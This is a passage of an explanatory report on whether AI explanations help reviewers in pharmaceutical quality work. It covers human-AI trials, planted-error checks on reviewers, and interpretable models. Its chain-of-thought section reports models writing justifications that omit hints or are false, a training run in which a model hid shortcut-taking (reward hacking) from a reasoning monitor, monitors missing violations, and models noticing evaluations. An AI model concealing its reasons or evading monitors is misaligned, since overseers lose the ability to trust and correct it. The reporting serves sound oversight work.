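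The averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could easily spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews, so they learned to rely on it less.

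A confidence score did surprisingly well by comparison. The AI got eight of the 50 beer reviews wrong, and seven of these were among the 25 on which it was least confident, so someone who took more care with those 25 would have rechecked nearly all of the mistakes. This depends on the confidence scores being well calibrated, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their calibration before the experiment.

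### A formula in plain sight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people do better with a model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula itself.

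People who saw a formula with only two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more likely to follow it on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who saw a black box.

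A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the price more, and the ones who could see the formula did about as well as the ones who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

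The participants were not estate agents, and the study tested only one formula for apartments, so the results may not hold for tablets. Still, the red message would be easy to copy. Software could warn a reviewer that a batch's moisture lies outside the range of the training data without explaining the prediction.

### Heat maps in a factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favorable result for explanations, in a task that resembles vial inspection. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers approved or rejected 200 images of circuit boards, of which 28 were defective. All the workers saw a quality score from an AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map that marked suspected defects. Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions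 in 50 chest X-rays.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on good items and the accuracy on defective ones.)

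The factory workers with heat maps did better on every measure than those without, and took no longer, at about five seconds per board. But the AI's accuracy figures imply that it made only five mistakes for them to catch, missing two defective boards and wrongly flagging three good ones. Workers with heat maps therefore overruled about 4.8 of the five on average, and those without about 4.3. The heat maps helped workers find three more of the 28 defects, but nearly all of that gain came from defects that the AI had flagged and workers without heat maps let through. Boards the AI got wrong can account for at most half a defect.

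With heat maps, the radiologists improved only because they followed correct outputs more often. They overruled slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes with heat maps (2.5 on average) than without (2.9), though again there were only five mistakes.

The factory result probably differed because workers could check the heat map against the image. If the map marked a missing component, a worker could look at that spot and see whether the component was there. A faint lesion on an X-ray is harder to confirm, and the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could not have confirmed a diagnosis by looking at the marked bones. Senoner and colleagues suggest another reason why the gain was smaller in an earlier experiment, apparently Jabbour's. Its participants also saw biased explanations, which may have reduced their trust in the good ones.

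If this is right, heat maps have a reasonable chance of helping people who inspect vials, because they can see a crack once the map highlights it. The case for SHAP charts in process monitoring is weaker. A reviewer can't tell by looking at a tablet whether 75% of it will dissolve in 30 minutes, and so can only judge whether the chart seems plausible.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to drug inspection. Thirty pharmacists compared pictures of filled pill bottles with reference pictures, 100 with AI help and 100 without. Half the pharmacists saw a checklist of whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the AI's predicted probabilities, which shows how uncertain the AI is but not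 why.

The AI wrongly approved two misfilled bottles. Pharmacists with the histogram rejected these 83.3% of the time and those without it 76.7%, a difference of only about two decisions in 30. The results for the 16 good bottles that the AI wrongly rejected are more reliable. Pharmacists without AI accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly rejected such a bottle, pharmacists accepted it only 86.2% of the time with the histogram and 81.2% without it.

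Across all bottles, pharmacists with the histogram were 93.1% accurate, compared with 94.2% for those with the checklist alone. Yet *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), a separate analysis of the trust ratings, found that the histogram increased pharmacists' trust in the AI. A company that surveyed only its staff's trust would have chosen the less accurate display.

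Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, now an old model, as either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the group that saw only a single diagnosis.

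Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't really support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with little or no explanation. Part of the reasoning's advantage came from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. The clearest result is that radiologists followed the list of five diagnoses far too readily, accepting its top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong.

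Reviews of the medical literature are also mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports both positive and negative effects of explanations and uncertainty displays. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when a SmoothGrad heat map was added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. In another of the eight, people preferred counterfactual images to LIME, but the participants were non-experts and the study measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction.

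A company could also ask reviewers to decide before they see the model's output. This removed the harm caused by the visible formula in the apartment experiments, but studies of clinicians have had mixed results. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which physicians made better diagnoses when the advice came second, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse because they rarely changed their minds. The paper's own experiment, with 50 pharmacists, measured trust, not accuracy. Trust fell most when the AI challenged a pharmacist's correct decision to accept a bottle, so people may soon stop paying attention to a system that interrupts them with false alarms.

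### What FDA safety reviewers accepted

*Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety reviewers at the FDA received two AI tools for adverse-event reports. It is the closest thing to evidence from the kind of work the drug industry does. One tool finds duplicate reports. Its developers matched the clinical features it uses to the ones reviewers already used by hand, and showed how those features led to each match. The reviewers accepted this tool, and one said it had found cases they would have missed. The other estimates how likely it is that the drug caused the event. The reviewers did not accept it, partly because it explained too little and left no room for their own knowledge.

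This feedback is about whether people want to use a tool, and nobody tested whether the displayed features helped reviewers reject false matches. Such a test would be feasible for duplicates, because a reviewer can compare two reports and settle whether they are duplicates. It would be much harder for causality, because an experiment can't count the errors reviewers catch if experts disagree about which outputs are errors. When three FDA experts sorted reports into two groups, roughly "possibly caused by the drug" and "unlikely or impossible to assess", all three agreed on only 61% of them.

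### The tool that never rated a packaging deviation as high risk

Even careful reviewers can miss a model's errors. In Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026, Sachin Bhandari described a tool that rated deviations. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. But the model was trained only on data from a sterile manufacturing site. It never rated another site's packaging deviations above medium, because the reports lacked words such as "sterile".

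Bhandari and the client found the fault only in a periodic review, when they compared a few months of ratings by site. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a single rating would probably not have revealed this. Suppose an operator at the packaging site reports that 200 cartons carry the label of a different strength of the drug. The tool rates this as medium, and the explanation module gives two reasons, that the report describes a labelling problem and that it does not mention sterility. Both are true, and a busy approver might well find them sensible. To object, the approver would have to know that the training data contained no packaging deviations that deserved a high rating, and a breakdown of one report's words doesn't show this.

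Each rating also looks normal on its own. If 10% of the site's deviations deserve a high rating, a tool that works properly still has a 35% chance of giving none in a run of ten. For a run of 60, the chance is about 0.2%, which is low enough to justify an investigation.

Trending has its own blind spots:

- A packaging site may really have fewer serious deviations than a sterile one. The company needs something to compare the ratings with, such as the site's ratings from before it had the tool, or a sample that an expert rates again without seeing the tool's answer.
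- If the tool had underrated deviations equally at every site, a comparison by site would have shown nothing.
- A company that compares 20 sites and investigates every result with less than a 5% chance should expect about one false alarm each time.

Trending is also slow, because the company has already acted on months of wrong ratings by the time the pattern appears. A warning about unusual inputs, like the red message in the apartment experiment, might have stopped the first packaging report. The deviation tool needed both trending and a warning of this kind. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*, Arif Azad, a validation director at Pfizer, makes a related distinction between tools that support a decision while the process is running and tools that look at past records in monthly trends or periodic reviews. He expects tighter control of the first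 because they can influence immediate quality decisions.

### Measuring the reviewer

Draft Annex 22 would in some cases have companies monitor a reviewer's work as they would any other manual process, and the FDA recommends testing the person and the model as a team. Neither sets out how to measure a reviewer's performance in routine work. Kovrr, a vendor of risk-management software, suggests four measures in a blog post: how often the reviewer overrules the model, how often the reviewer is right to do so, how long each review takes, and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. This is one vendor's opinion, but the measures are sensible and most companies could collect the data.

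The override rate is the easiest to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose three people each review 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Outputs overruled | Rightly overruled | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Reviewers A and B have the same override rate, although A is excellent and B is hardly better than C. A second expert has to check the overruled outputs to tell A and B apart. A falling override rate can mean either that the model has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking its outputs. Azad says that some staff over-trust a model because it looks sophisticated, while others reject it because it is unfamiliar. Comparing override rates between reviewers who see similar cases should help to identify both groups.

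Time per case can then support or weaken a suspicion. A 400-word deviation report takes well over a minute to read, so a reviewer who approves most such reports in 15 seconds isn't reading them. But the Siemens workers with heat maps needed only five seconds per board and found 93% of the defects. The company therefore needs to know the normal time for each task, which it can measure by timing reviewers known to do it well.

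The most direct test is to insert outputs known to be wrong, called planted or seeded errors, into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer overrules. A few planted errors would be enough to identify, within a day, a reviewer who approves everything. Some reviewers do this even when they know they are in a study. In the Siemens experiment, Senoner and colleagues excluded two of the 56 workers for "obvious misbehavior", which they defined as approving every board.

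Smaller differences in how often reviewers catch errors take longer to detect. If a reviewer gets five planted errors a week and catches 48 of 60 over 12 weeks, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%. The planted cases must also look like real ones, and the company needs a reliable way to remove them before they affect a real batch or safety report.

How often errors appear also matters. Lester and colleagues lowered their pill model's accuracy from its usual 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough mistakes. People who see a wrong output every few minutes are probably more alert than those who see one or two a day, so both experiments and heavily seeded review queues may make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are in routine work.

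A company could test its explanation module the same way, by showing explanations for a random half of the cases and comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch in each half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 85%, it would need about 120 planted errors with explanations and 120 without. Six reviewers who each get five planted errors a week would reach that total in eight weeks. The company should also track how often reviewers overrule correct outputs, because a module that makes them suspicious of everything would also lead them to catch more planted errors.

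Planted errors show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Bhandari's client could have planted badly rated deviations from the sterile site in the queue for a year, and the quality team could have caught them all, without anyone learning that the tool did not work for packaging.

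## Can a language model's own stated reasons serve as the explanation?

A language model's stated reasons can't serve as the explanation on their own. They often make a sensible argument that a reviewer can check against the facts, but in experiments they regularly leave out something that changed the answer. Citations to source documents are more useful to an inspector, because anyone can look up the cited passage without knowing how the model arrived at it.

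Companies now use language models to draft deviation reports, classify adverse events and summarise safety cases. Draft Annex 22 would exclude these models from critical manufacturing uses, though EMA was reconsidering that exclusion around the time of its 2026 workshop. Even with the exclusion, the models can still produce a lot of text that people rely on.

### Where the reasons come from

Suppose a refrigerator full of vaccine warms to 11 °C for six hours, and a language model rates the deviation as minor. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the model writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before the rating, that reasoning becomes part of the input from which it computes the rating. If it gives the rating first and explains it only when asked, the explanation can't have influenced the rating. Similarly,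 software may find passages in the batch record and give them to the model before it writes, or the model may add citations after the text is finished.

| What the model supplies | What an inspector could check | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | Whether the facts are right and the rating follows from them | Whether these considerations decided the rating |
| Justification after the answer | The same | How the model arrived at the rating |
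| Citations | Whether the passage exists and supports the statement | Whether the model used it, or overlooked one that contradicts it |

A justification that a model writes after answering can be wrong about how it computed the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct arithmetic, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that the model had used it.

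Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every critical factor, and the steps must be sound. The fourth seems out of place, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would include its errors, and they concede that it isn't strictly required. In the refrigerator example, the model might write that the product is stable at 25 °C for 48 hours and that the excursion was therefore minor. Even if both statements are true, the reasoning fails the first two conditions if the model would have given the same rating to a product with no stability data.

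They also suggest why such failures are common. This kind of network does many calculations in parallel and may reach an answer by several routes at once, while the text can follow only one at a time.

Researchers often overlook the problem. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025, and 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

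### Experiments with hints

In the usual test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match, the hint very probably caused the change, so the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In an early test of whether models state the real reasons for their answers, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models then tended to choose that letter for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whichever answer the model had picked.

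Those models were not trained to produce long reasoning, as later models were, so Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on two that were. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, the researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which summarizes the same study, reports that they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

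Young's own, much larger experiment tested 12 open-weight models on 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. He left one kind, a reordering of the options, out of the main analysis because it rarely worked. The other five changed the answer to the hinted one 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and bigger models weren't consistently better. By these figures, in about one in ten runs with one of these five hints, the model switched to the wrong answer without acknowledging the hint.

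Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time. This is a problem for quality work, because deviation reports are full of hints like the last two. The site's quality manager may have written that the event looks minor, or the form may show the rating from an earlier draft. These rates come from exam questions and may not carry over to deviations, but a company could run the same test by adding and removing the manager's comment.

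The rates also vary widely with the study and the method of counting. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned its hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study, 59% in another that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young thinks his hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed in between. Even on the same transcripts, he got 69.7% overall with one automatic classifier and 82.6% with another. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. The more generous classifier counted any mention of the professor, while the stricter one counted only reasoning that relied on the professor's view. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to C, the generous classifier would count the response but the stricter one might not.

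Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is what a user would normally see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as the models suppressing the information. Another possible explanation is that the prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask for reasons, so many answers were probably short. Either way, a company that saves only the final answer would lose most of the mentions of the hint. It should check before buying whether the vendor lets it keep the full reasoning.

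### Is an omission the same as a false account?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts an incomplete account as unfaithful. Any short text leaves something out, and reasoning that does not mention a hint may still have produced the answer.

Researchers ran other tests on reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced all of the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the reasoning had mattered. In another, they made the model unlearn individual steps. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that had failed the hint test passed one of these tests. The unlearning test is lenient because the reasoning passes if any single step in it matters.

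Their best evidence separates two ways a hint can change an answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the same things with the hint present. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

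Suppose the model gives "minor" a probability of 20% when nobody has suggested a rating. Adding the manager's comment but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 35%, a direct effect of 15 points. Removing the comment but using the reasoning the model wrote with the comment present raises it from 20% to 50%, an indirect effect of 30 points. In this invented case, most of the manager's influence passes through the reasoning, even if the text never mentions the manager.

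Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in most of their settings, sometimes larger than the direct ones. So the written arguments do influence the answer, and a mistake that a reviewer finds in them matters. But the reviewer still can't see that the model chose those arguments after reading the manager's opinion. A GxP record has to be complete, so this omission is a defect whether or not researchers call it unfaithfulness.

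They also ran models many times on the same question and counted how often at least one of the texts mentioned the hint. If 4 of 20 texts mention it, a reviewer who reads one has a 20% chance of seeing it, and a reviewer who reads ten of them has a 96% chance. For one small model and the professor hint, at least one text mentioned the hint close to 90% of the time with 16 runs. Almost any rate above zero rises like this with more runs, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the model was merely being brief. In the small models, repetition barely helped with hints hidden in formatting or data tags, which resemble the pre-filled fields of a quality form. Still, running a tool several times and comparing the reasons is a simple way to find factors that one text leaves out.

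Most of these experiments used small models, although the main results also appeared in two larger ones. The automatic judge that decided whether a text mentioned the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the texts that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

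### Google's training run

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the text the model wrote before answering. A shortcut here means scoring well without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases.

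*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording.

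A drug maker could repeat this mistake without noticing if it fine-tunes a drafting model on feedback from reviewers who mark down any draft whose reasoning mentions the release deadline. The model may learn to omit the deadline from its reasoning even though the deadline still affects its rating. This extrapolates from one small run, but the company can easily guard against the risk by scoring only the ratings, not the reasoning.

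The problem may also grow as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research in which better base models and some design changes improved what models can do without writing out their reasoning. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

### When the reasoning tells a reviewer something

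Written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. To work out how many hours a batch spent above 8 °C from 40 temperature readings, a model may well have to write down intermediate totals, and an error in one is likely to show up in the result. For this reason, Barez and colleagues expect reasoning to be more faithful on hard tasks, though they want researchers to identify which tasks qualify. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a blog commentary on Google's report, thezvi similarly notes that the model can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, but then does worse on hard tasks.

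Many tasks that drug makers give to language models are easy. A model can probably rate a familiar kind of deviation, or recognise a report of a heart attack as serious, without writing out any reasoning first. The reasoning it writes for such a case may still look as careful as its reasoning for a hard one.

A company can test whether the model's stated reasoning affects its rating by deleting or altering a step and checking whether the rating changes. If it does, the model may only have reacted to text unlike what it would write, much as SHAP can query a model on combinations of inputs that never occur. If the rating stays the same, the step may still have mattered, because the model can reach the same answer in another way.

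Some errors in a model's stated reasoning can be found just by reading it, without an experiment. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and two lines later uses the correct value of 13. The answer is right, but it can't have come from the steps as written. An attentive reviewer can catch this kind of inconsistency in a deviation report too.

A second AI system that checks a model's actions can miss more violations when it also reads the model's reasoning. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another OpenAI model's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained why the checker missed more. The reasoning may have made the violations sound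 justified, which would be a machine version of automation bias. Exame also mentions tests in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone had not, so the effect evidently depends on the setting. A company that plans such a check should measure how many violations it misses with and without the reasoning.

Models may also detect when they are being tested. In another OpenAI study that Exame describes, the output of six models mentioned a suspected evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. A hint test that uses obviously artificial deviations could therefore give a misleading result, so it would be safer to use real past reports with one detail changed.

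### Citations a reviewer can check

A citation is easier to check than a stated reason because it only has to identify a source that supports the statement. If a safety summary reports that the patient recovered two days after stopping the drug and cites page 3 of the hospital letter, a reviewer can check page 3 without having to know how the model found it. This suits GxP well, since inspectors already trace statements back to source records.

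Citations can fail in several ways, and some are much easier to detect than others:

- The cited passage does not exist. If the model has to quote the passage word for word, ordinary software can search the source for it and reject any quotation it can't find.
- The passage exists but doesn't support the statement. Page 3 may say that the patient was "improving", which is not the same as recovered. A person usually has to judge this.
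- The passage supports the statement, but another one undermines it. Page 7 may say that the patient stopped a second drug on the same day, so the recovery says little about the first.

The last failure is the most dangerous because every citation in the summary is correct. A reviewer can find the failure only by reading the rest of the source, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

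A company therefore needs to measure two error rates on its own documents, one for citations and one for omissions. It could check a random sample of citations against their sources. If 6 of 300 citations don't support their statements, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. At 2%, a report with 25 citations has a 40% chance of containing at least one bad one. For omissions, an expert could list the facts that each summary should contain, without seeing the model's version, and count how many are missing. A tool that includes only the statements with the clearest support could make very few citation errors and still omit many facts.

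Citations also help only if reviewers check them. A summary with a page number beside every sentence looks well supported, so a busy reviewer may trust it without checking. Showing the cited passage next to each statement would make checking faster, and the software could log whether the reviewer opened the source.

A correct citation doesn't explain a model's judgement. A hospital letter can show that a patient had a heart attack three days after the first dose, but not why the model rated the drug a "possible" rather than a "probable" cause. The company can have the model cite the criteria it is supposed to apply, and the reviewer can then apply them to the cited facts. This gives the reviewer a reason for the decision that doesn't depend on the model's stated reasons.

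### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's written reasoning with its internal computation. In one case Barez and colleagues describe, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had started from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there. Zaman and Srivastava used a simpler technique, the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate numbers into the words they most resemble. Words such as "professor" appeared partway through the computation even when the written reasoning never used them.

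These methods can show in a laboratory that a model's account of its reasoning is unfaithful, but they can't yet produce a faithful one for routine work. According to Barez and colleagues, the methods that give a detailed picture mostly scale poorly, while those that need less computation are coarse or show only correlations. Changing a model's internal activity to test an idea can also change more than the researcher intended. Most of the methods look at one token at a time, but if an inspector asks why the model rated an event as minor, the answer may depend on all of the roughly one thousand tokens in an 800-word deviation report.

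## Would an interpretable model, or testing alone, serve better?

For data in tables, a drug maker should usually try an interpretable model first and use a black box only if the gain in accuracy is large enough to matter. Black boxes are harder to replace when the data are images. Both kinds of model need rigorous testing, which is better evidence of safety than a post-hoc explanation, but only for the conditions tested. Explanation modules are most useful to developers, who can investigate odd explanations.

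### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable models. She wrote that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", meaning that they must misrepresent the model for some inputs. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would equal the model, and a company could use the explanation alone.

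This reasoning works for a global surrogate, which tries to reproduce every output. The small decision tree fitted to the tablet model predicts 73% for a batch where the core model predicts 70%, and a tree without such errors could replace the model. But many explanations don't try to reproduce the model. "With normal compression force, the prediction would have been 82%" is exactly true of the tablet model, but nobody could use it to predict the next batch. The reasoning therefore supports only a weaker claim, that explanations must be either wrong somewhere or incomplete. Even a perfect copy might be as hard to read as the original, and then there would be no reason to replace the model with it.

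Another reply, from Holm (2023) in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, is that a simplified account of a model could be useful in the same way as the ideal gas law. The law is not completely true of any real gas, yet it helps people understand why a heated gas expands. Holm admits that explanation methods would first have to meet the standards of tested scientific models, which is a big condition. Physicists know roughly at which pressures the gas law fails, but a reviewer with a LIME chart has no such limits to go by.

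Rudin's other objections don't depend on the word "must". An explanation can leave out so much that it is useless. Her example is a photograph whose heat maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. A second model can also match a black box's outputs while using different inputs. Here her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. She would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions".

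Finally, a company that adds an explanation module to a black-box model has two models to troubleshoot and, under GxP, to validate and keep under change control.

### Models that people can read

The simplest candidate is a linear formula with few inputs. A method called LASSO produces one by penalising large coefficients until most are zero.

A scoring system is a linear formula with small whole numbers, which people can add up on paper. Here is an invented one for the risk that a manufacturing deviation leads to a rejected batch:

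| Fact about the deviation | Points |
|---|---|
| Product was open to the room | 2 |
| A limit was exceeded for more than an hour | 1 |
| The same deviation occurred in the last 90 days | 1 |
| Staff caught it before the next process step | −1 |

Rudin's example, which predicts rearrest, turns a score $s$ into a risk of $1/(1+e^{1-s})$. On that scale, a deviation with 3 points has an 88% risk and one with −1 has a 12% risk. An algorithm chooses the facts and the points by balancing accuracy against size. For rule lists and decision trees, the version Rudin gives is

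$$\min_{f}\;\frac{\text{cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n} + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$ and 2,000 past deviations, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects the predictions for at least 20 of them. A list of three such rules, using only age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

Generalised additive models replace each coefficient with a curve. The most popular kind, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), also includes some pairs of inputs:

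$$g(\hat{y}) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve that a reviewer can plot, and $g$ converts the prediction to the scale on which the terms add up. *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* notes that the curves are the model itself, not an approximation of it. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* describes how the software builds the curves from shallow trees and keeps a pair of features only if it improves performance.

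For the tablet model, a formula with separate effects for force, moisture and particle size, fitted to the eight hybrid batches, predicts 72.5% for the new batch instead of 70%. Adding effects for the three pairs of inputs changes the prediction to 70.4%. The remaining error comes from an effect that appears only when all three inputs change together, which this kind of model can't represent.

People can't always interpret a curve just because they can plot it. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) finds that the surfaces EBMs learn for pairs of inputs are often too irregular for people to check against what they know. Koike restricts every pair to one simple bell-shaped surface, and on six datasets the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs.

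Chemists have long used another readable model, partial least squares, to measure moisture and other properties from near-infrared spectra. It combines hundreds of wavelengths into a few weighted sums, called latent variables, and fits a linear formula to those. If 50 wavelengths all rise with water content, the first latent variable is roughly their average. If one detector then reads 5 units too high, the average moves by only 0.1, so the moisture estimate barely changes. Under the model, that shift corresponds to all 50 readings moving by 0.1, so the software can flag the one that moved by 5 and warn the operator of a faulty input without an explanation module. With many latent variables, though, the combined weights can swing between positive and negative at neighbouring wavelengths, and a chemist may no longer be able to interpret them.

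Hybrid models build in known physics or biology. Many tablets dissolve roughly along the curve $D(t) = 100\,(1 - e^{-kt})$, so a company could train a model to predict only the rate $k$ from the process data. For a batch with 70% dissolved at 30 minutes, $k$ is 0.040 per minute and the curve gives 45% at 15 minutes. If the laboratory measures 60% at 15 minutes, the curve is wrong for this product even if the 30-minute prediction was right. With a black box that predicts only the 30-minute value, the laboratory can check only that value. But if a neural network predicts $k$, the step from process data to $k$ is still opaque. A milder approach is to constrain the model, for example so that predicted dissolution never rises with compression force.

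People can misread all these models when inputs are correlated. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a linear weight as the expected change per unit of one input "while holding the other predictors fixed". In the dryer, the two temperatures always rise together, so nobody has ever seen one change while the other stayed fixed. Visible formulas can also distract people. In the apartment experiments, those who could see the formula corrected its worst error less than those who could not.

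### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth when the data are tables of meaningful inputs. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

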